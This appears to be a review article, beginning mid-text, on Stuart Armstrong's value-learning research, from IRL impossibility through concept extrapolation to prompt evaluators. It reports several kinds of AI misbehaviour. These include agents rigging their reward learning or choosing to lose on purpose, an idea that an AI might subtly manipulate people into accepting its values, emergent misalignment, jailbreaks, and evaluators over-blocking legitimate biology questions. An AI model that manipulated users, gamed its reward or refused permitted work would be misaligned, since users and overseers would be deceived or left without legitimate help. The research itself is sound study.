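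The sandwich example comes from a reader of that post, who thought one such action was enough to rule out the anti-rational and indifferent readings. The reader argued that there are plenty of natural assumptions to choose from, so needing some is not a strong argument against IRL. Armstrong replied that each judgement of this kind removes only some of the candidates, and that many of the rest are still simpler than the reasonable one. Anyone who adds enough judgements to single it out is in effect writing it by hand. The reader then proposed a scoring rule that favours pairs that predict behaviour well and reward functions that rank what people do above what they avoid. But that rule still assumes that people mostly do what they want, so it would tend to count a regular mistake as a preference.

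Research on the problem continues. LessWrong's *Value Learning* index page lists a 2025 series by Joar Skalse on partial identifiability in reward learning and misspecification in IRL.

### Normative assumptions

People do infer each other's wishes, though, and often agree about them. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" because they concern which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They see their result as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People apply these assumptions without effort but can't easily spell them out, so Armstrong concluded that designers would have to build them into an AI deliberately.

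One researcher objected that a superintelligent AI would know what people want even if no one had defined it. Armstrong answered that it would know what people say they want, or what they would agree to after reflection, but that "what humans want" isn't a fact about the world until someone decides what counts. Better prediction doesn't settle what counts. Language models may supply some of the missing assumptions, since they learn from people's writing about each other. Armstrong later noted that such a model can turn a description of someone's behaviour into a statement of their goals. Mindermann doubted this would be reliable, because text that links behaviour to goals is rare and often wrong, and people find it hard to put their goals into words.

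Armstrong's view that even low impact depends partly on human values comes from a similar problem. Starting a nuclear war and switching on an orange light both have effects that spread across the universe. A low-impact AI has to treat the first as a big change and the second as a small one, but it can't derive that distinction from physics. Hitler and Gandhi would largely agree on the distinction, though, so the AI needs only the part of human values that nearly everyone shares. Armstrong holds a similar view of corrigibility, an AI's openness to being corrected or shut down. He is confident that corrigibility requires some human values, and suspects that it requires so many that achieving it would almost amount to solving alignment.

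### Building U_H

In his 2019 post Research Agenda v0.9, Armstrong set out his own attempt to supply the missing assumptions. He aimed to construct U_H, a single utility function for one human, H, at about one moment. He gave this approach at least a 10% chance of working, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be very useful for other methods. He saw many practical gaps in the plan but no large conceptual ones, though he added that the organisers of the original Dartmouth conference could have said the same about their plan to develop AI over a summer.

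The agenda starts from partial preferences, which exist in a person's mental model of a situation and compare options along one axis, with the rest held constant. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he gave the example of going to the cinema and preferring to bring a friend. The person's model contains the film, herself and the friend, and almost nothing else. People may lie about their preferences or fail to act on them, but Armstrong assumes that they prefer whatever they model as better at that moment. This gets around the impossibility result by using what happens inside the brain, not only behaviour. It is still a normative assumption, as he says. Brain data alone can't show that this is the right thing to count as a preference.

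The AI then has to work out what the symbols in someone's head refer to, which philosophers call the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong wants to treat this as an empirical question. If a pattern of brain activity stands for rabbits, it should predict that there's a rabbit nearby or that the person is about to talk about rabbits. If a pattern is thought to mean hunger but appears only when someone is having sex, that interpretation is wrong. Most concepts also come with a "web of connotations", other ideas that usually go along with them. Someone who wants "natural" food may want food that is healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and these ideas make more sense in unfamiliar situations than "natural" does.

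People have only a few preferences in mind at any moment, so the agenda fills in the rest with "one-step hypotheticals", short questions about imagined situations, such as being in space with your family. The questions have to be short because a long story could create the preference it was meant to reveal. The agenda allows extreme situations but gives the answers less weight, because familiar concepts may not apply there. Armstrong's example is a race of people bred to be slaves, who strongly want to be slaves but don't enjoy it. Most people's objections to slavery rest on coercion and misery, and it isn't clear what those objections imply here.

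Next, the AI groups similar preferences and extends each one to cover all possible worlds. It then puts them on a common scale, where Armstrong chose at the time to set the best outcome at 1 and the average outcome at 0. Finally, it multiplies each preference by its strength and adds the results. Armstrong expects most contradictions to become compromises at this point, because few preferences are exact opposites.

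In an example with invented numbers, a woman is choosing between four evenings. Her wish for cake has a weight of 3, her wish to keep fit 2 and her wish for company 1. Each wish is met on two of the four evenings, so on the common scale it scores 1 when met and −1 when not. She also has a meta-preference, or preference about her preferences, that long-term wishes should count for more than cravings. Suppose this doubles the weight on fitness.

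| Evening | Cake | Fitness | Company | U_H with weights 3, 2, 1 | U_H with weights 3, 4, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café with a friend | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cake at home alone | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Run with a friend | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Run alone | −1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The meta-preference changes the best evening from the café to the run with a friend. It does this only by changing a weight, so the procedure still produces an answer.

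Armstrong treats identity preferences, such as wanting to understand black holes yourself, separately from preferences about the world, such as wanting somebody to understand them. He thinks identity preferences are more fragile, so he suggests combining them using a softened minimum instead of a sum. If a future scores 10 on one preference and −10 on another, the sum is 0 but the plain minimum is −10, so with a minimum, a great success in one part of a person's identity can't make up for the loss of another.

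Some meta-preferences concern the procedure itself, such as a philosopher's wish to give more weight to higher-order principles. To avoid circularity, Armstrong lets each meta-preference apply only to those below it in an ordering. He has no full solution for preferences that refer to themselves.

The main protection against disaster is that U_H includes all of a person's preferences. If the procedure is drifting towards killing everyone, a strong preference against that pulls it back. Armstrong adds checks from outside the formula because some worries, such as the fear of a siren world, don't fit easily into a weighted sum. He also wants the result to remain acceptable under small changes. Someone torn between maximising total and average happiness might weight them 50–50 or 45–55, and an AI might create very different futures in the two cases, but neither should be a disaster by her present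 standards.

### Limits and objections

The utility function U_H represents a person, H, as she is. It corrects preferences that rest on false beliefs, but if H is evil, U_H will reflect that. The agenda leaves open how to combine the utility functions of different people, including those who want others to suffer.

Armstrong avoids having people refine their values until they are fully consistent. He once imagined a version of himself who keeps wanting to be more compassionate. This version comes to value insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally removes the humans to protect the rocks. Each step looks like an improvement to the person taking it. But people want to keep learning morally, and Armstrong admits he can't fully explain how that would differ from values drifting at random.

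His other main worry is that people would reject any values a machine worked out for them, so he suggests involving them in the process. He also wrote that if U_H were known to be fairly safe, it might be right for the AI to subtly manipulate people towards accepting it. One reader pointed out that people who discovered this would trust the AI less and might rebel more, which seems a serious problem for a method meant to respect people's preferences.

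LessWrong's moderators curated the post, selecting it for wider attention, and called it useful and comprehensive. Wei Dai questioned the claim that standard machine learning could extend partial preferences to all possible worlds. For example, he values positive conscious experience but can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. He thought an AI might first need to learn how people do philosophy. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning can't yet solve this problem, but replied that it belongs to symbol grounding, which moves the difficulty to an earlier step without reducing it.

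Another reader doubted that a utility function is the right form for values. Armstrong defended it mostly on grounds of stability. Someone who prefers maple pie to cherry pie, cherry pie to chocolate mousse, and mousse to maple pie can keep switching between them, and what she ends up with depends on the order of the offers. He expects such pressures to push people towards utility functions anyway. He also argued that a utility function can represent almost any preference, even a rule against ever doing something. But this flexibility does little to settle how to weigh one value against another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly that preferences leave out much of what human values mean and that some values may have no common scale. If that is right, the weighted sum fails at the step of assigning weights.

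Charlie Steiner, who also writes about value learning, liked the outline more than most proposals but thought it had too many hand-designed parts. He compared it to early image recognition, where researchers built in features they understood and their systems were then outperformed by large models with more computing power. He also worried about meta-preferences, since people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. When the interviewer on the Future of Life Institute podcast raised the point about computing power, Armstrong said image recognition is different because researchers can check whether the answer is right. Nobody has a correct list of human values to check against, so more data can't show whether a procedure has oversimplified them.

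That is a good answer, but it also makes his own procedure hard to test. Steiner's later agenda, *New year, new research agenda post*, keeps the idea of meta-preferences. An AI would generate a huge number of predictive models of people, each with its own account of what they value, and score them using labelled examples and some starting rules. It would then adjust the rules to fit how people want to be modelled. For instance, a smoker might want the AI to treat her craving as an addiction, even if treating it as a wish predicts her behaviour well. Steiner acknowledges that the plan still needs several "miracles".

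### Rigging the learning process

An AI that asks people about their values while also trying to satisfy them has a reason to steer the answers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem using the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Being a banker is easy and earns 10 points, while being a doctor is hard and earns 1. The child adopts whichever goal the parent names. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its own goal by choosing which parent to ask.

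They call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's actions can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. This can lead to absurd choices. If asking the mother loses the child a point under either goal, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from being a doctor, even though asking the father would be better under either goal.

Removing this incentive isn't enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it wants the other side to win. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process isn't riggable, but the agent will swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

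The stronger condition is that the process be "uninfluenceable", meaning that facts about the world settle the correct reward function and the agent can only discover those facts. One way to achieve this is to tell the agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but it learns nothing by doing so about what the person would have written. The counterfactual Oracle works in a similar way.

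Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where the agent could collect money or a stethoscope. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking, continued to give each career equal weight and pursued the money. It expected 4.9 points but scored −0.1 by the correct standard. An agent that used what the mother would have said collected the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

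The fix requires designers to get a great deal right in advance, because a learning process that people can change while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers also have to define terms such as "parent" and "asking", which brings back the symbol grounding problem.

### After version 0.9

Armstrong called the agenda a prerelease and planned to refine it into version 1. In October 2019 he published a full toy model for preference learning. He later pointed a would-be contributor to it, saying that the open problem was to make its ideas work better and more generally. In the Future of Life Institute interview he had said that contradictory, changeable and manipulable values were relatively easy to deal with, and that the hard part was people's lack of settled preferences about situations they have never considered. He later worked on that problem under the name "concept extrapolation",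 and in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) he placed it at the very centre of AI alignment.

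## Making values carry over to new situations, 2020 to 2026

By 2020 Armstrong thought most problems in AI safety had a common cause. Designers describe a goal using one model of the world, and then they or the AI move to another model in which the description no longer determines what to do. He called this problem "model splintering".

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses the example of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because everything else about dying soon followed. A police AI with that definition would now arrest heart transplant surgeons. The old concept has splintered. Moving to "brain death" is concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. If the AI's goal is to prevent deaths, the goal breaks down along with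 the concept. Armstrong and his colleagues call this "value splintering" and the repair "value extrapolation".

### When a reward splinters

Armstrong's formal version describes a model by its features F, the situations E in which it is meant to work, and the probabilities Q it assigns to some features given others. For an ideal gas, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount, and the gas law supplies the probabilities. A better model might add the size of the molecules. A single situation in the old model, such as a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure, then becomes several, such as a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen.

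A reward written for the old features must be rewritten for the new ones. Suppose an AI earns a point for every "rube", a smooth red cube, in a world where the only other objects are furry blue eggs. It makes no difference whether the AI counts red things, smooth things or cubes. Then the AI encounters a furry red cube, which earns a point if it counts red things but not if it counts smooth things. The reward has splintered, because two natural ways of rewriting it agree on every old situation and disagree on the new one. Armstrong acknowledged that the definition depends on vague terms. Without some limit on what counts as natural, the AI could also count "red things except this one", and every new object would splinter every reward.

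Under this idea, an AI would become more careful, or ask for help, when the possible versions of its reward start to diverge. Armstrong had complained that other cautious designs have a setting for how careful to be but no good way to choose it.

It doesn't help with features that never varied in training. An AI that learns to tell happy people from sad ones might replace everyone with happy-looking robots, because none of its examples were robots. Armstrong suggested penalising worlds that would have been improbable in training, for instance by maximising R + α log Q, where α sets the weight of the penalty. He also gave a version that multiplies the penalty by the shortfall from the maximum reward, but this would remove the penalty where the reward is highest. He thought the basic idea was too restrictive, since even the passage of time makes the world differ from training conditions.

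His most detailed example is an AI that runs a company and learns from past business decisions how to maximise the share price. It avoids obvious failures such as hacking the stock ticker, but it has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, to serve as personal assistants. It gives prototypes to the shareholders at their annual meeting. As the AI planned, the public is horrified, the government bans further production and the company shuts down, leaving the shareholders with the only teddies in existence, which bring them prestige, listen well and make them more popular online.

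"Value to the shareholders" used to rise and fall with the share price, but now the shareholders have gained something while the price is zero. People can at least look for a sensible way to compare that gain with the zero share price. The harder question is whether anyone should make such teddies, because few people have thought about it. Armstrong said he could decide either way, depending on what the teddies feel and want. He expects a superintelligent AI to face cases like this constantly, since even a mostly good plan has strange side effects that the AI must either accept or spend resources to avoid.

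One reader questioned whether splintering was the same thing as an ordinary failure to generalise. A classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs might learn to go by colour and then misclassify a white cat, even though its model hasn't changed. The reader therefore wanted to distinguish unfamiliar surroundings from splintering, which occurs when an AI revises its own features. Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered if the same remedies might work for both. The reader replied that it matters for prevention, because designers would watch the surroundings in the first case and restrict the revisions in the second.

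Another reader asked what the idea added to "underspecification", the machine-learning term for when many different models do equally well in training. It may not add much for image classifiers, but it adds more in cases like the teddies, where people's own concepts no longer clearly apply and there is no correct label.

### A company for value extrapolation

Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who had been working with him on AI safety, founded Aligned AI in Oxford in February 2022. EA Forum's *Aligned AI* page describes it as a benefit corporation that aims to reduce existential risk through value extrapolation. Gorman had sometimes asked Armstrong how alignment research would get into the AI systems people were building. He would answer that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar companies would include it, and she would ask about everybody else. They founded the company to reach those other developers.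 Gorman compared its future product to bridge-design software, which engineers buy because they want their bridges to stay up, whatever the regulations.

That March, Armstrong wrote in *We're Aligned AI, AMA* that value extrapolation included almost all his previous ideas. The partial preferences in his 2019 agenda would be easier to combine if an AI could extend them well. His work on low impact fits too. An AI that extended the concept of power, instead of following the formula in Turner's impact penalty, would have no reason to use the subagent loophole. Aligned AI called value extrapolation necessary and almost sufficient for alignment.

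Some readers of the founding announcement, *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, were sceptical. One who knew Armstrong's work downvoted it because it promised progress on a long-disputed idea without explaining what had changed. Armstrong replied that the problem was central, so any progress on it would help with alignment in general, and that the team had already found some of the key concepts. Another reader thought the approach sounded like coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Armstrong said that Yudkowsky's method extrapolates a person and then reads off that person's values, while his own extends features from one model to another and can begin without any information that people exist.

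A third reader asked how anyone would know the problem was solved. Armstrong compared the problem to NASA's position in 1968, when engineers couldn't test a moon landing but could test many of its parts. He would want a proposed method to succeed wherever people can test it fully, for example by having an AI run a school from a list of moral principles. He would also want strong theoretical arguments about extreme situations, serious attempts to break the method, and a look inside the AI. The reader found most of this familiar and doubted anyone could supply the theoretical arguments. Armstrong agreed that the list wasn't very novel.

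### Lions and huskies

According to *What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?*, the plan is to generate the ways of extending the reward data that are consistent with training, and then choose a safe one.

Aligned AI's first test problem was to train an image classifier on pictures of lions and huskies. Every lion is in a desert and every husky is in snow, so the labels fit the animals and the backgrounds equally well. An ordinary classifier tends to learn whichever difference is simplest, often the background, and doesn't show that the labels could be read another way. The company wanted to get one classifier for the animals and another for the backgrounds from the same pictures, without anyone labelling the two separately.

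| Picture | Classifier that uses the animal | Classifier that uses the background |
|---|---|---|
| Lion in the desert (training) | Lion | Lion |
| Husky in snow (training) | Husky | Husky |
| Lion in snow (new) | Lion | Husky |
| Husky in the desert (new) | Husky | Lion |

The new pictures can be unlabeled, but some must show an animal against a background it didn't have in training. The program can then look for classifiers that agree on the training pictures and disagree on the new ones. A person can see how each one labels a lion in snow and so tell which goes by the animal and which by the background.

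Armstrong told AXRP that he learned from an even simpler task that unlabelled data help determine which extrapolations are worth considering. Each image in the task shows two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could use the upper left curve of a zero or any of hundreds of other fragments. The top and bottom digits are the useful features if the unlabelled images include a zero above a one, but other features become useful if the images include digits made of mismatched halves.

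The company also published a benchmark, HappyFaces, in which every smiling face in training has the word "happy" written on it and all the other faces have "sad". It challenged other researchers to separate the two features better than it had. Koen Holtman, who also writes about AI safety, discussed with Armstrong whether entrants could use what they already knew about faces and text. Armstrong wanted to rule this out as cheating. Holtman accepted that for a benchmark, but said that if he were buying a safety product he would want it to contain a lot of knowledge about its field. Gorman, who posts as rgorman, agreed that companies need engineers with such knowledge. She described the benchmark as a toy version of a tool that would help them notice when features that occurred together in training no longer do so in a system already in use.

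People still bring in hidden knowledge when they decide what counts as a feature. Armstrong conceded on the AXRP podcast that humans are the ones who judge HappyFaces to have exactly two interpretations.

CoinRun, a simple platform game, poses the same problem for an AI that acts. In training, the agent gets its reward for reaching a coin that is always at the far right of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" fit equally well. When researchers moved the coin, ordinary trained agents tended to ignore it and run right. In 2023 Armstrong, Gorman and colleagues reported that their agent, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), could solve this challenge without new reward information from the changed levels. This is a better test than sorting pictures because the agent has to act on the goal it picks. But it is still a game with two obvious candidate goals, which makes it much simpler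 than the teddies example.

ACE also learned to separate tanks from dark skies in a set of photographs that showed tanks only on cloudy days. Armstrong later warned that such tests are easy to misread. A well-trained image model could probably pass them now because it has seen so many tanks and dogs, so passing wouldn't show that it can cope with anything unfamiliar.

### Choosing between extrapolations

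Many readers thought the main idea was to have the AI ask people about unclear cases. In a reply to one of them, collected in *All of Stuart_Armstrong's Comments + Replies*, Armstrong apologised for having "again failed to communicate" what the company was doing. He said that asking people was a minor part of the method and that he had repeatedly tried to play it down. On AXRP he called it a stopgap for AIs much less capable than people. He thought the harder step was getting a good extrapolation onto the list at all, and that most of the problem is already solved if an AI is hesitating between making people happy and making videos of happy people.

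One option is to have the AI maximise a cautious mixture such as log R₁ + log R₂, where R₁ counts happy people and R₂ counts videos of them. Suppose it has the resources for ten units. Ten videos and no happy people score minus infinity, nine videos and one happy person score about 2.2, and five of each score about 3.2. The AI would make many pointless videos, but it would also make many people happy.

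Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, asked about cases where mixing fails. For example, the record of Bitcoin transactions keeps reaching new lengths. If someone has always wanted more money in the bank, past evidence can't rule out that they will want less once the record reaches a certain length. After that point the two extrapolations, wanting more and wanting less, are exact opposites, so they have nothing in common for a mixture to use. Armstrong answered that such a reversal should leave some trace in what the person says or does, and that the AI should ignore the possibility if there is no trace. People's meta-preferences also count against it, because hardly anyone wants their values to flip for no reason.

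Filan kept asking how a program would represent this. Armstrong suggested scoring each extrapolation on its simplicity, whether it reverses itself without cause, and how well it fits people's meta-preferences. These criteria are reasonable, but someone has to choose them, as one would expect from his earlier impossibility result.

Filan also asked whether concepts have a single correct extension. Armstrong said that some do, since a car painted a new colour is still a car, but that others have several. The everyday idea of heat, for example, led both to the physicist's definition of temperature and to the study of how warmth feels. He was encouraged by historical examples such as the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which was fairly direct even though it went well beyond what the original authors intended.

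Turner agreed that people handle such shifts well but disagreed about what to learn from it. He wanted researchers to study what generates the skill and warned against copying the procedure. Armstrong thought the procedure might matter more, because it comes from evolution and experience of our actual world, and these may not carry over to very different worlds. Turner replied that he had meant the principles by which people learn during their lives. They also disagreed about how stable human values are. Armstrong holds that they look stable mostly because humans are so limited, and that people who could change themselves without limit would probably lose much of what they now value. Turner didn't see why, and asked whether someone who understood the effects of each value-changing pill would really choose one that went against their present values.

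Another reader said concept extrapolation was one of the few alignment ideas he used often, but he was confused about what should happen after an AI detects a conflict. Programmers can show someone a picture of a lion in snow, but they may have no way to show anyone two very complicated concepts inside a future AI.

### Language models that check other language models

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Gorman and Armstrong proposed having a second language model read each prompt before the chatbot did. They told this evaluator to judge prompts as Yudkowsky might if he had a strong security mindset. The evaluator gave its verdict before its reasons, so the reasons could only justify a decision already made. Armstrong agreed to reverse the order. He also thought developers should eventually retrain models to keep instructions separate from the text they are judging. The AI safety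 researcher Beth Barnes agreed with the aim but said it was hard to achieve robustly.

They returned to the idea in 2025 and tested it against known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Their results suggested that LLaMA-3-8B, a small model, could do the job about as well as Anthropic's Claude. On a set of normal prompts, Claude blocked none and LLaMA blocked one, a harmless question about dating.

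Next they gave Claude all 128 questions in ProtocolQA, with several different instructions. OpenAI had used this set of questions about laboratory procedures to assess whether one of its models could help people make biological weapons.

| What Claude had to look for | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| Dangerous prompts or attempts to trick the model | Under 8% |
| Anything that would worry a security-minded Yudkowsky | About a third |
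| Details from a science that could aid in making weapons | 12.5% |
| Details from a science whose experts could conceivably help make weapons | 64% |
| Details from a science related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear research | 100% |

All the questions were about biology, so the last three instructions should have covered every one. Armstrong and Gorman suspected that the word "weapons" made Claude look for a link to weapons that the instructions didn't require. They concluded that evaluators can work well but are sensitive to small changes in wording.

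A reader pointed out that an evaluator can block every dangerous prompt by blocking everything, so the test should also measure how often it blocks safe ones. Armstrong replied that it had blocked none of the mundane prompts. He accepted that the test needed questions between mundane and useful for weapons research, but he wasn't sure what those would be, because laboratory skill is useful for both harmless work and weapons research. This is a big gap in the result, because working biologists ask questions like the ones in ProtocolQA, and an evaluator that blocks all of them would be of little use in a laboratory.

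In March 2025 Armstrong and Gorman wrote about emergent misalignment. Other researchers had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions. Armstrong and Gorman compared the model to a drunk. In their view, the training had lowered its inhibitions and let out things it had already learned from people, without giving it a new set of bad goals. In the comments, Armstrong proposed scoring questions by how likely people are to give misaligned answers, then checking whether the retrained model goes wrong on the same ones.

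The evidence supports only part of this reading. The original experiments found that the retrained model refused harmful requests much more often than a model trained to comply with them, which is odd if its main problem is weak inhibitions. Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers found patterns inside such models that correspond to a "misaligned persona", and could strengthen or weaken the bad behaviour by adjusting them. This fits Armstrong and Gorman's view that the material for the bad behaviour was there before the extra training. But it also suggests that the training made the model take on a particular bad character, not just lose restraint.

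In August 2025, Armstrong, Gorman and a colleague applied the evaluator idea to whole conversations. Their "AI chaperone" monitors a chatbot's exchanges for signs that the user is forming a one-sided emotional attachment to it. They tested it on 30 invented dialogues, checking each one five times and counting it as flagged only if all five checks found such signs. It caught every dialogue in which an attachment was forming, usually within the first few exchanges, with no false alarms. Thirty invented dialogues are too few to show how well it would work with real users, whose attachments may develop over months.

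### Value generalisation in 2026

In 2026 Armstrong started a new series of posts and renamed the old problem value generalisation. He was looking for colleagues, critics and money to start a research organisation or, preferably, a company that would build on the work at Aligned AI. The programme has three stages. An AI would first learn to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters to people's values, and stop. It would then learn to work out which concepts are relevant, so it could ask a person a useful question. Finally, it would extend values correctly with less and less help.

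In *Value generalisation 2*, the technical case for the programme, Armstrong argues that people do the first two stages mostly by instinct and that language models lack this ability. His example draws on the story that Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes responded by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong described a similar scene to Claude but called the chicken only a small, pale and rather stupid "fellow". Claude noticed the resemblance to the story but still took the "fellow" to be human. Armstrong admits that the wording was misleading but says that this was the point, because an AI should notice when a description leaves out something important. But many people would have given the same answer, and one trick question is weak evidence about what models can't do.

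A reader objected that anyone watching Diogenes could see the chicken, while Claude had only a few words to go on. Armstrong agreed that better scene descriptions would solve that case but expected them to fail elsewhere. He cited self-driving cars, which he said still need human oversight because they can't deal consistently with new situations. However, driverless taxis do carry passengers in several cities, with staff who can help remotely. AI systems also now solve previously unsolved research problems, which makes it harder to argue that they only recombine what they have seen. Armstrong says his programme doesn't depend on this claim. He thinks the work is more urgent if models are learning to generalise well, because an AI could understand what people would want without adopting it as a goal.

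Another reader argued that language models already absorb human values from human writing, so their values should extend to about as many situations as people's do. On this view, the main danger is that later training spoils what the model has learned. Armstrong answers arguments like this by saying that nobody should rely on good values emerging by themselves. He wants to build the process of extending values into the AI's goals from the start. His eventual aim is a "pre-aligned" AI, whose moral concepts are so closely tied to its factual ones that it becomes more moral as it learns more. When a reader asked how anyone could verify this, he said that a good theory of generalisation would let people test, and to some extent prove, that the AI extends human values at least as well as a person would, but he doesn't yet have such a theory.

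The first part of *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026), posted on 31 August, presents most alignment failures as failures to generalise values. The second part deals with the risks of the research. Armstrong expects any method for extending values to make AI more capable in general, because an AI has to learn a lot about smiling, hormones and the brain to work out what "happiness" should mean. He would rather add that ability to weak systems now than to powerful ones later. He also prefers that a company do the research, because it can keep dangerous findings private. He doesn't expect to be immune to commercial pressure himself, and proposes an ethics board to resist it.

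Armstrong calls his initial results promising but has withheld some details of the method. He plans to set benchmarks for each stage, and says trying to solve value generalisation is the best way to find out whether it is a single problem.
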